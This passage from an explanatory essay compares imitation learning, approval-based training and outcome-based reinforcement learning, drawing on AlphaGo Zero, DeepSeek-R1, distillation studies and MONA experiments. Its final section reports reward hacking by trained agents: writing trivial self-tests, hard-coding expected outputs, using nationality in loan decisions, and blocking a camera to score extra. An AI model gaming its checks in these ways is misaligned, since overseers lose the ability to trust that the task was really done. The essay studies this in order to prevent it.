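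In a simulation of such a system, an ordinary copier's error grew over time. Taking random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but smaller errors by the end than any learned policy. Among the learned policies, a diffusion policy, which generates its actions step by step from random noise, did better than the ordinary copier. Committing to four or eight actions at a time improved the diffusion policy further. Both techniques are common in robotics but fall outside the theorem's conditions.

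Plain copying also keeps errors limited if the expert's own movements are spread widely enough around her usual path. If the demonstrations lack this variety and the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors. But these are worst cases. Foster and colleagues tested a walking figure that also has continuous controls, and the systems trained to copy did no worse on longer walks.

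### A lock with a million combinations

An agent trained on outcomes learns from its own attempts, so it finds out where its mistakes lead. On long tasks, however, it may get no reward to learn from until it first succeeds. For example, a lock with 20 switches, each set left or right, has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) combinations. If the agent is rewarded only for getting every switch right, guessing at random takes about a million tries on average. A single demonstration would reveal the combination, as would a single attempt in which an overseer who knows it approves or disapproves of each of the 20 choices.

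How long a million tries take depends on the task. In a simulation that runs a thousand tries a second, they take about 17 minutes. If each try were a ten-minute phone call to a hotel, they would take about 19 years.

Cleverer exploration sometimes makes them unnecessary. In the version of the lock in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a wrong choice ends the attempt at once. Random guessing still takes on the order of $2^H$ attempts, but an agent that remembers where each attempt ended needs at most 21, because it learns the right choice for one more switch from each failure. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a lock without this clue, where the agent sees the same thing at every step whether or not it has gone wrong. With $A$ possible actions and $m$ steps, every learner needs on the order of $A^{m-1}$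 attempts, or about half a million for two actions and 20 steps. Booking a trip has both kinds of step. A website rejects an impossible date immediately, but nobody may notice an overlooked baggage rule until the traveller reaches the airport.

Demonstrations can also give reinforcement learning a start. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a guide, such as an agent trained on demonstrations, takes most of the steps at first and leaves the last few to the learner. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier. With a guide that knows the combination, the learner would first guess the last switch, then the last two, and so on. Random guessing would then take about 40 tries in all, two for each switch.

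Uchendu and colleagues prove that the guide need not be an expert, as long as it reaches the situations a good agent would reach often enough, even if it then chooses badly. The number of attempts needed then grows as a power of the task's length, not exponentially as it can for learners that explore at random when they know nothing. Learners that deliberately seek out uncertain options can also avoid exponential growth in many tasks, but they need an estimate of their own uncertainty, which is hard to get from a neural network.

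*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) gives the most direct formal comparison. It describes its method as imitation learning, but an expert can supply the value of every action in the situations the learner reaches, which makes the method closer to approval-based training. The paper measures regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the expert over all its attempts. In the task, the learner chooses left or right at each level of a branching tree, and any penalty comes only at the end.

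In a tree with $S$ positions, the regret of any reinforcement learner after $N$ attempts is at least on the order of $\sqrt{SN}$. If an expert supplies exact action values, regret can be kept to the order of $\ln S$. For a million positions and a hundred million attempts, these are about ten million and 14, leaving out constant factors. Regret is much lower with the expert because each answer rules out half of the remaining tree, while a reinforcement learner has to visit the branches to learn their value. If the expert's values are noisy but unbiased, the corresponding figure is under a million.

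The tree is a favourable case for expert help, because exploring one branch teaches the reinforcement learner nothing about the others. For general tasks with a limited number of situations and actions, Sun and colleagues find that the guarantees for their method and a leading exploration algorithm differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{HAS}$. With 20 steps ($H$), two actions ($A$) and 1,000 situations ($S$), the factor is 200. Their analysis assumes an optimal expert and doesn't count the work of producing the action values, which may be harder than doing the task.

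### Rating steps or checking results

Learning should be easier with feedback on every step than with feedback only on the final result. Researchers have compared the two directly, usually by rewarding each step and adding up the rewards over the whole attempt. This method needs a similar amount of labelling to approval-based training, though it is not approval-based in the strict sense.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) found in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step rewards can have less of an advantage than people assume. They consider a fixed set of attempts that covers enough of the situations and actions a good agent would need. A learner given only the total reward for each attempt can look for step rewards that add up to those totals. For example, if trips with the Madrid connection do worse than similar trips without it, the best fit gives the connection a low reward. The learner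 can then train on the inferred step rewards.

They conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. In their guarantee, the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the task's length, so a task five times as long could require 125 times as many. This is an upper limit, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

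Jia and colleagues also found that when training adds up step ratings, it matters what the ratings measure. An action's advantage works as a step reward, but its full action value may not. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than what a given policy would do on average in the same situation. The choice doesn't matter for an agent trained by approval in the strict sense, because the two measures differ by the same amount for every option in a given situation, so the best option is the same under both.

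The result about recorded attempts only partly holds for a learner that has to collect its own. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that explores efficiently with outcome feedback, provided that the possible policies all stay within a modest range of situations and actions. But they also construct tasks in which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, it grows only with the square of that number. These tasks have two steps, so the difficulty does not come from their length.

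*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives figures for training a judge to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning. The hard case is a set of systems that can't be told apart by their final answers, each with one hidden step where it errs more often. Labelling the steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 for 100 steps. Both factors equal $n/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of steps.

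Rating every step reduces the number of examples needed but increases the number of labels. Each example needs 20 or 100 labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about three times as high for the shorter chain and nearly five times as high for the longer one. If people write the labels, this could take more of their time. The same caution applies to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where step feedback beat outcome feedback at every scale when both used the same number of solutions to mathematics problems, rather than the same number of labels.

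### How much information each signal contains

Information theory offers a rough way to compare all the signals. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose each of the booking agent's 20 actions is a choice among 1,000 options.

| Feedback on one trip | Most information it can contain |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Approval or disapproval of each action | 20 bits |
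| Complete demonstration | about 200 bits |

A pass-or-fail result gives a full bit of information on average only if the agent succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because most results are failures, which were already expected and so add little information. At one success in a million, the average is about 0.00002 bits.

Toby Ord of Oxford University applied this comparison to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, where a model imitates written text, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits later, once the model can predict most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million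 tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pre-training.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord gives several reasons they may matter less than they seem to. A model may not absorb all the information it receives. Partial credit could provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it produces great depth in the skills it targets, and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth.

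*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) extends the objection about relevance. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which would be puzzling if bits per token were what mattered. The essay argues that the few bits in an outcome reward are about the goal, while most of the bits in imitation are about something else. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

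The essay is explicitly speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. It also treats a single bit as pure signal, although a successful trip can reinforce a careless choice that happened to do no harm. According to the essay, however, the shortage of bits is still a real obstacle for agents that start from nothing. Outcome reward can improve a model that already has most of the necessary skills, but it provides too few bits to teach a language from scratch, and an agent that never succeeds receives no useful information.

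Bits per token measure computational efficiency but leave out people's time. Pre-training uses text that people have already written, and a program can check millions of outcomes, whereas 200 bits from a new demonstration may take an expert half an hour. The comparison can also mislead if it ignores the computation used to run the model after training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer takes about 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore spend less on training and more on each answer.

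### When each method needs the least data

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds before training begins. If a booking takes 20 actions and all of them must be right, an agent that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90 per cent per action it succeeds about once in eight attempts. At 96.6 per cent it succeeds about half the time, the rate at which a pass-or-fail result provides the most information.

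Outcome reward needs the least human data when the agent already succeeds fairly often and a program can check the result. New attempts then need no human labels, so the agent can make as many as the developer can afford to run. If success is extremely rare and failed attempts provide no information about how to improve, a few demonstrations can replace an enormous number of attempts.

Imitation needs the least data when the expert handles the task consistently, the learner can match the expert, and the actions are distinct choices such as words or clicks. Under these conditions, a long task is not a problem by itself. If the learner can only approximate the expert, the developer may need DAgger, which requires extra labels from the expert. Those labels are worth collecting when the expert can show the learner how to recover from mistakes. For continuous control, the developer may need more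 varied demonstrations or practice with the real system.

Approval requires the fewest attempts when the overseer can reliably rank the agent's available actions, especially when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to copy. It may still need more labels than outcome reward, because someone or something has to judge individual steps. It therefore suits tasks where each attempt takes a lot of resources but judging an action takes few.

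The methods also work in sequence. Demonstrations could raise the booking agent's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent per action. About one attempt in eight would then succeed, and training could switch to outcome reward. The demonstrations would replace most of the exploration instead of adding to it.

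## What have games and language models shown about copying against optimising?

In 2017 DeepMind tested whether a Go program needs human games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. For comparison, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in recorded human games, then compared how well the two programs played.

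### A Go program without human games

On professional games outside the training data, the network that copied people correctly predicted the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days of training. The copying network also played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match against Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days, playing 29 million games against itself, and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

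Better engineering contributed a lot to the 100–0 score. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Master is a fairer comparison, because it used the same network design and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Its rating was 327 points lower. But Master also used some hand-written Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not, so its defeat does not prove that the human games held it back.

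The cleanest result is therefore the first, which compares two networks of the same design. The network that copied a fixed collection of human games, many of them by amateurs, played worse than the one trained by self-play, but the comparison does not show how well a network could have played by copying a stronger demonstrator.

In fact AlphaGo Zero had a stronger demonstrator, which it produced itself. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using its network to judge the positions it reached. The moves it chose after this search were usually much better than the network's first choices. Training then adjusted the network to minimise

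$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction of who will win, $z$ is the actual result, $p_a$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the probability the search gives it. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is ordinary imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy the search, so DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher.

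This closely resembles amplification, with search as the strengthening step. In Go, search raised the finished network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it played its first choices, to 5,185. AlphaGo Zero only partly meets Ngo's challenge to reach superhuman Go without looking at outcomes. The network learned to choose moves by copying the search, but the search depended on $v$, which was trained to predict the winners of real games.

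Go suits direct optimisation unusually well. The score captures the whole goal, and the program could play 4.9 million games in three days without anyone labelling a move. One side wins even when both play at random, so the learner gets useful feedback from its first game. Because its opponent is always about as good as it is, it wins roughly half its games, so the results stay informative. The booking agent has none of these advantages. If it clicked at random, it would almost never book a trip, and it would learn little from its failures because they would all get the same result.

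### Three ways to train for the same mathematics test

A language model that wrote random words would never solve an equation. Developers therefore start reinforcement learning from a model that has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of text, so the comparison between imitation and direct optimisation is about how to continue training that model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most informative comparisons in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The scores below are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The large model scored 15.6 before any of this training.

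| Model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (large) | Outcome reward only | 77.9 |
| R1, first stage (large) | Copying thousands of demonstrations | 59.0 |
| R1, second stage (large) | The same, then outcome reward | 74.0 |
| R1, finished (large) | The same, then more copying and more reward | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (smaller) | Outcome reward only | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (smaller) | Copying R1 | 72.6 |

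DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. It left out demonstrations because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no demonstrations of how to do so.

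Copying a few thousand demonstrations achieved about 70 per cent of the same improvement. That is a large gain from so few examples, but it may depend partly on the earlier run, since DeepSeek trained other models on reasoning that R1-Zero had produced. Copying also fixed problems that the outcome reward did not measure. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. On a test of following instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6, while R1 scored 71.7 after its first stage and 83.3 when finished.

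In mathematics, reinforcement learning seems to have brought the large model to about the same level whether or not it was first trained on demonstrations. The finished R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, about half a problem out of thirty, but 9.3 points lower on a Chinese olympiad.

For the smaller model, copying worked much better than reinforcement learning. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 25.6 points lower than the same model trained only to imitate 800,000 of R1's answers. The experiments with small students and strong teachers lacked this comparison. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and seen no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3, while a similar model that copied R1 reached 55.5.

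But the copier's low cost doesn't include the cost of training R1. DeepSeek first had to train that 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to produce answers worth copying. It concluded that copying is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

"Outcome reward only" also needs some qualification, because R1-Zero's base model had already imitated a good deal of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it had not added them deliberately.

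### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

If a model has already seen so much reasoning, reinforcement learning may only make it use what it knows more reliably. An average score cannot settle this, so researchers give the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is

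$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds very little to pass@1, but the model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

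Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained on outcome reward did better with one attempt or a few, but base models without this training overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

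A model with 256 attempts may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is even harder.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, suggesting it might have produced them itself, although they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model that had copied DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that copying a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested could not.

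That conclusion is easy to overstate. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right, so a model that learns to solve it half the time has become more useful. Whether a solution was "already there" is also a matter of degree. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could have played any brilliant move by accident, but it did not yet know how to play Go well. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed given an enormous number of attempts, and they chose limits that a laboratory can reach in practice.

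There is also a simple mechanical reason for the limit. Many developers use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and training compares them with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the weight

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ measures the spread. If every attempt fails, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With 16 attempts at a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries, this happens 98 per cent of the time.

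Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this observation to design a remedy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. A teacher supplied worked solutions to about twenty of these, the model copied them, and reinforcement learning continued on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen demonstrations were enough for the models to begin solving new problems, and reward then made them reliable at those problems.

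Cai and colleagues mention other studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning without this kind of help also extended what a model could solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open. Recent measurements of ordinary runs often show the older pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

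These experiments used smaller models and shorter training runs than leading developers use, so they don't establish the limits of reinforcement learning at a larger scale. But they suggest why demonstrations matter more for language models than for Go, where a program playing against itself always has an opponent it can sometimes beat.

### What models carry over, and what they forget

A training method can also have a hidden weakness if the model learns one task but fails at a slightly different one. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared copying and optimising for this weakness. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the usual name for training a language model to copy worked examples.

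In one task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with "left" or "right" instead. Before further training, it chose the right action 80.8 per cent of the time when answering this way. Reinforcement learning on the compass version raised this to 91.8 per cent, while copying examples of that version lowered it to 1.3 per cent. In a card game where the value of the picture cards changed, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while copying lowered it to 3.4 per cent.

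A score of 1.3 per cent is far below chance, so the model probably kept answering with compass points out of habit. This failure is real but narrow, because every example the copier saw used the same rule and nothing in its training penalised it for ignoring the instructions. The reinforcement learner also had an advantage, because Chu and colleagues trained it on examples first. Without that stage, its answers were not in a usable format and reinforcement learning did not work.

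Later studies have made the contrast less sharp. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' examples lacked long chains of reasoning. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites a study in which copying such reasoning, with varied prompts, generalised better than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) mentions that the contrast may also arise because reinforcement learning automatically concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Problems that the model always or never solves get zero weight, so they don't affect training. Developers could choose examples for copying in the same way.

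The evidence on forgetting is stronger. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell after copying, most steeply in the models trained on mathematics.

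The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues showed why in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as even or odd, and could do so by answering with any digit of the same kind. If it already tends to answer "4" for a picture of a 4, it can keep doing so under outcome reward. Training the network to copy a demonstrator who answers "8" changes its behaviour for no benefit, and each such change risks disrupting something else it has learned.

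If this is right, the forgetting comes from the demonstrations rather than from copying itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training the network to copy the correct answers closest to those it already gave. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Copying the outputs of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Movement accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for language models, compared with 96 per cent for the digits.

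*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory. Under its assumptions, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a right answer, whereas copying keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. In practice, reinforcement learning also loses some valid strategies, as the falling scores at 256 attempts show. In the study's experiments, a student that copied a larger model from its own family beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on a test of graduate-level science.

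Copying examples of a new task can make a model forget earlier abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model learned to answer science questions sooner by copying than by reinforcement learning, but copying also damaged more of its earlier abilities. A developer training a specialist for one job may gladly accept that damage in return for faster learning.

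### A teacher that marks every word

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token instead of only at the end.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025, explains the method. The student writes an answer. The teacher does not write one, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. Each token $x_t$ then earns the reward

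$$\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(x_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each model gives to the token after everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If they agree, it is 0.

In one example, the question was how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as simple arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from what came before. This method assigns credit word by word, which a pass-or-fail result cannot do.

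The method descends from DAgger, but it also has the defining feature of approval-based training. Thinking Machines set the discount factor to zero, so the optimisation horizon is a single token, and found that a longer horizon did not help. The teacher model acts as the overseer, rating each action by the probability that it would have taken that action itself. The formula also includes the student's own probability, so that the student matches the teacher's whole range of choices instead of always picking the teacher's most likely one.

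The savings are large, but they refer to different alternatives.

| Alternative to on-policy distillation | Result on the 2024 AIME | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Copying more of a teacher's answers | About 70 for both | 9 to 30 times less computation |
| Reinforcement learning (Qwen team) | 74.4 against 67.6 | About 10 times fewer GPU hours |
| Repeating a finished reinforcement learning run | Same as the teacher | 50 to 100 times less computation |

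Thinking Machines began with an 8-billion-parameter student that had copied solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70 in about 150 steps. By extending a trend line, the company estimated that ordinary copying would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70. By that estimate, on-policy distillation uses 9 times less compute if the teacher's answers already exist and 30 times less if they have to be generated.

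The second comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba, whose student models started from the same point, with a score of 55. On-policy distillation reached a higher score than reinforcement learning, using 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. This comparison is the most useful one for a developer who already has a strong teacher model.

The third is the most revealing. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. The two models were the same size and could do the same things, so the difference must lie in how they learned. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy and very little to learn it. Once the search has succeeded, another model can learn the result quickly.

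On-policy distillation can also repair forgetting. Training a model on a company's internal documents raised its score on questions about them from 18 to 36 per cent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. Thinking Machines then used the original model as the teacher. The instruction-following score recovered to 83 per cent, and the score on the documents rose to 41 per cent.

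According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the laboratories that now use distillation all say they do so because a teacher can give feedback on every token. However, the student's own attempts may matter less than this suggests. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied one element at a time and found that the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence together explained much more of the difference than whether the student learned from its own attempts or the teacher's. The paper recommends ordinary copying as a standard comparison because copying requires less computation. Its students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly short solutions, so errors had less room to build up than in a long task.

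### Where the first teacher comes from

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found two limits to on-policy distillation. Students stayed below their teacher's performance, and smaller students fell further short. After training, a student's success rate with a single attempt also never exceeded the rate it could reach with many attempts before training. Nearly all the improvement came from problems that the student could sometimes solve at the start, as Yue and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. This makes sense because a teacher that only marks the student's attempts cannot reward an idea that the student never tries. Ordinary copying can introduce such ideas, and students that had first copied the teacher's solutions did slightly widen the range of problems they could solve.

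Training a student model to match a teacher token by token can even hold the student back. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation discourages correct solutions that differ from the teacher's. It proposes following the teacher only as far as the teacher's choices improve the student's final result, which reintroduces outcome reward. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) confirms that a stronger teacher is not always a better one.

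A student model can learn more from its teacher than right answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher that had been through extra reinforcement learning improved its students even when they practised only on problems the teacher could not solve. A teacher trained in the same way as the student did not help, even on problems it always solved. The student seems to learn how the teacher works through problems, and the reinforcement learning had given the teacher something new to pass on.

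Some student models do outperform their teachers. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), researchers made several copies of a model, trained each by reinforcement learning in a different field, and distilled them all back into the original. The student outperformed the teachers in their own fields when the distillation method pushed it further in the direction they had moved. But that direction came from the teachers' reinforcement learning, so the method builds on training with outcome rewards and does not replace it.

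The cost of imitation should include the cost of training the teacher. Suppose a reinforcement learning run costs 100 units and copying its result costs 2. A developer who wants one model saves nothing by copying, because the teacher has to be trained first. A developer who wants ten models of the same ability spends 120 units on one run and ten copies, instead of 1,000 on ten runs. On these figures, imitation is by far the less expensive way to spread an ability, but it can't produce an ability that no person or model has yet.

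In experiments so far, the original source of training has usually been either human-written text or a reliable measure of the outcome. Language models first learned from the text, and some improved further by training against such a measure. For mathematics, DeepSeek used rules that compared the model's answer with the known solution, and avoided learned reward models because it expected the model to exploit them. For writing and other tasks without such a check, it collected human examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

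AlphaGo Zero's search is the best evidence for a third source. It found stronger moves than the program's neural network chose on its own, and the network then learned to copy them. The search worked because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won at the end. A person who consults several AI assistants about a pension reform has neither advantage, and would have to rely on judgement alone to produce a better plan.

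## What have direct tests of approval against outcome reward measured?

Very few experiments have trained the same agent on the same task both by approval and by outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues ran the most direct ones, using a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The training is "myopic" because it optimises only one step ahead, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer tries to look further.

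### The same rewards, used in two ways

Both methods count the reward for the action itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the rewards that actually follow, while MONA adds only the overseer's forecast. Suppose the overseer gives the booking agent 0.3 for choosing a direct flight, and a successful trip earns 1 fourteen steps later. With no other rewards and no discount, the choice of flight receives 1.3 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.3 under MONA.

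Switching from outcome reward to approval takes only a small change to the training program. The developer cuts each attempt into one-step attempts and adds the approval to each step's reward. The agent still carries out the whole task, but later rewards no longer affect how training treats earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues could therefore give both methods exactly the same feedback in their main experiments.

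In the coding test, the agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the expected output, before writing the program. A language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, and the program's score was based on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The scoring criteria for the test cases did not include how well they covered the problem.

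Ordinary reinforcement learning led the agent to exploit that omission. For a program that counts items in a list, for example, an agent can write a test in which the list is empty and the answer is 0, then submit a program that always returns 0. The program passes this correct test but is useless. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent did better on those tests, despite earning a lower measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

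Under MONA, the program's later success did not count towards the reward for writing tests, so the agent had no reason to prefer easy tests, but it may not have had much reason to avoid them either. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with David Lindner, one of the study's authors. Lindner thought that the language model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would find a trivial test odd without being able to say exactly why. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer who judges tests slightly better than the instructions require.

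MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. Some agents wrote programs that listed the ten test inputs and returned the expected output for each. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this.

The experiment shows that approval can beat a poor outcome reward, but not how it compares with a good one, because the outcome reward came from tests the agent wrote itself. If the held-out tests had supplied the reward, the ordinary agent would have gained nothing by writing easy tests. The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this affected how the agent explored and learned.

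In another test, on invented loan applications, ordinary training scored higher by letting applicants' nationality influence decisions, even though the developers had tried to prevent this. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

### Two boxes and a camera

Both of those tasks have only two steps. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a game on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in one box, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. It earns about 0.9 for pushing in one box after ten moves and about 1.8 for pushing in both after twenty.

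The researchers produced the overseer's forecasts by calculating how well an agent that already played as intended would do from each position. With exact forecasts and a one-step horizon, the agent trained with MONA learned to push in a single box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, so that more of the real future rewards counted, this agent became more likely to block the camera.

They then added random noise to the forecasts. The noisier the forecasts, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no forecasts, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy ones. In this game, the agent did the task well mainly because of the forecasts, and the short horizon was mainly what prevented hacking.

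The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the cheating takes. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. In a real task, the developer would not know how many steps the shortest trick takes. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

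Training neural networks on the game gave similar results. Ordinary training produced agents that cheated in two of three runs, while MONA produced the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from an agent that always cheated, it removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the game from scratch.

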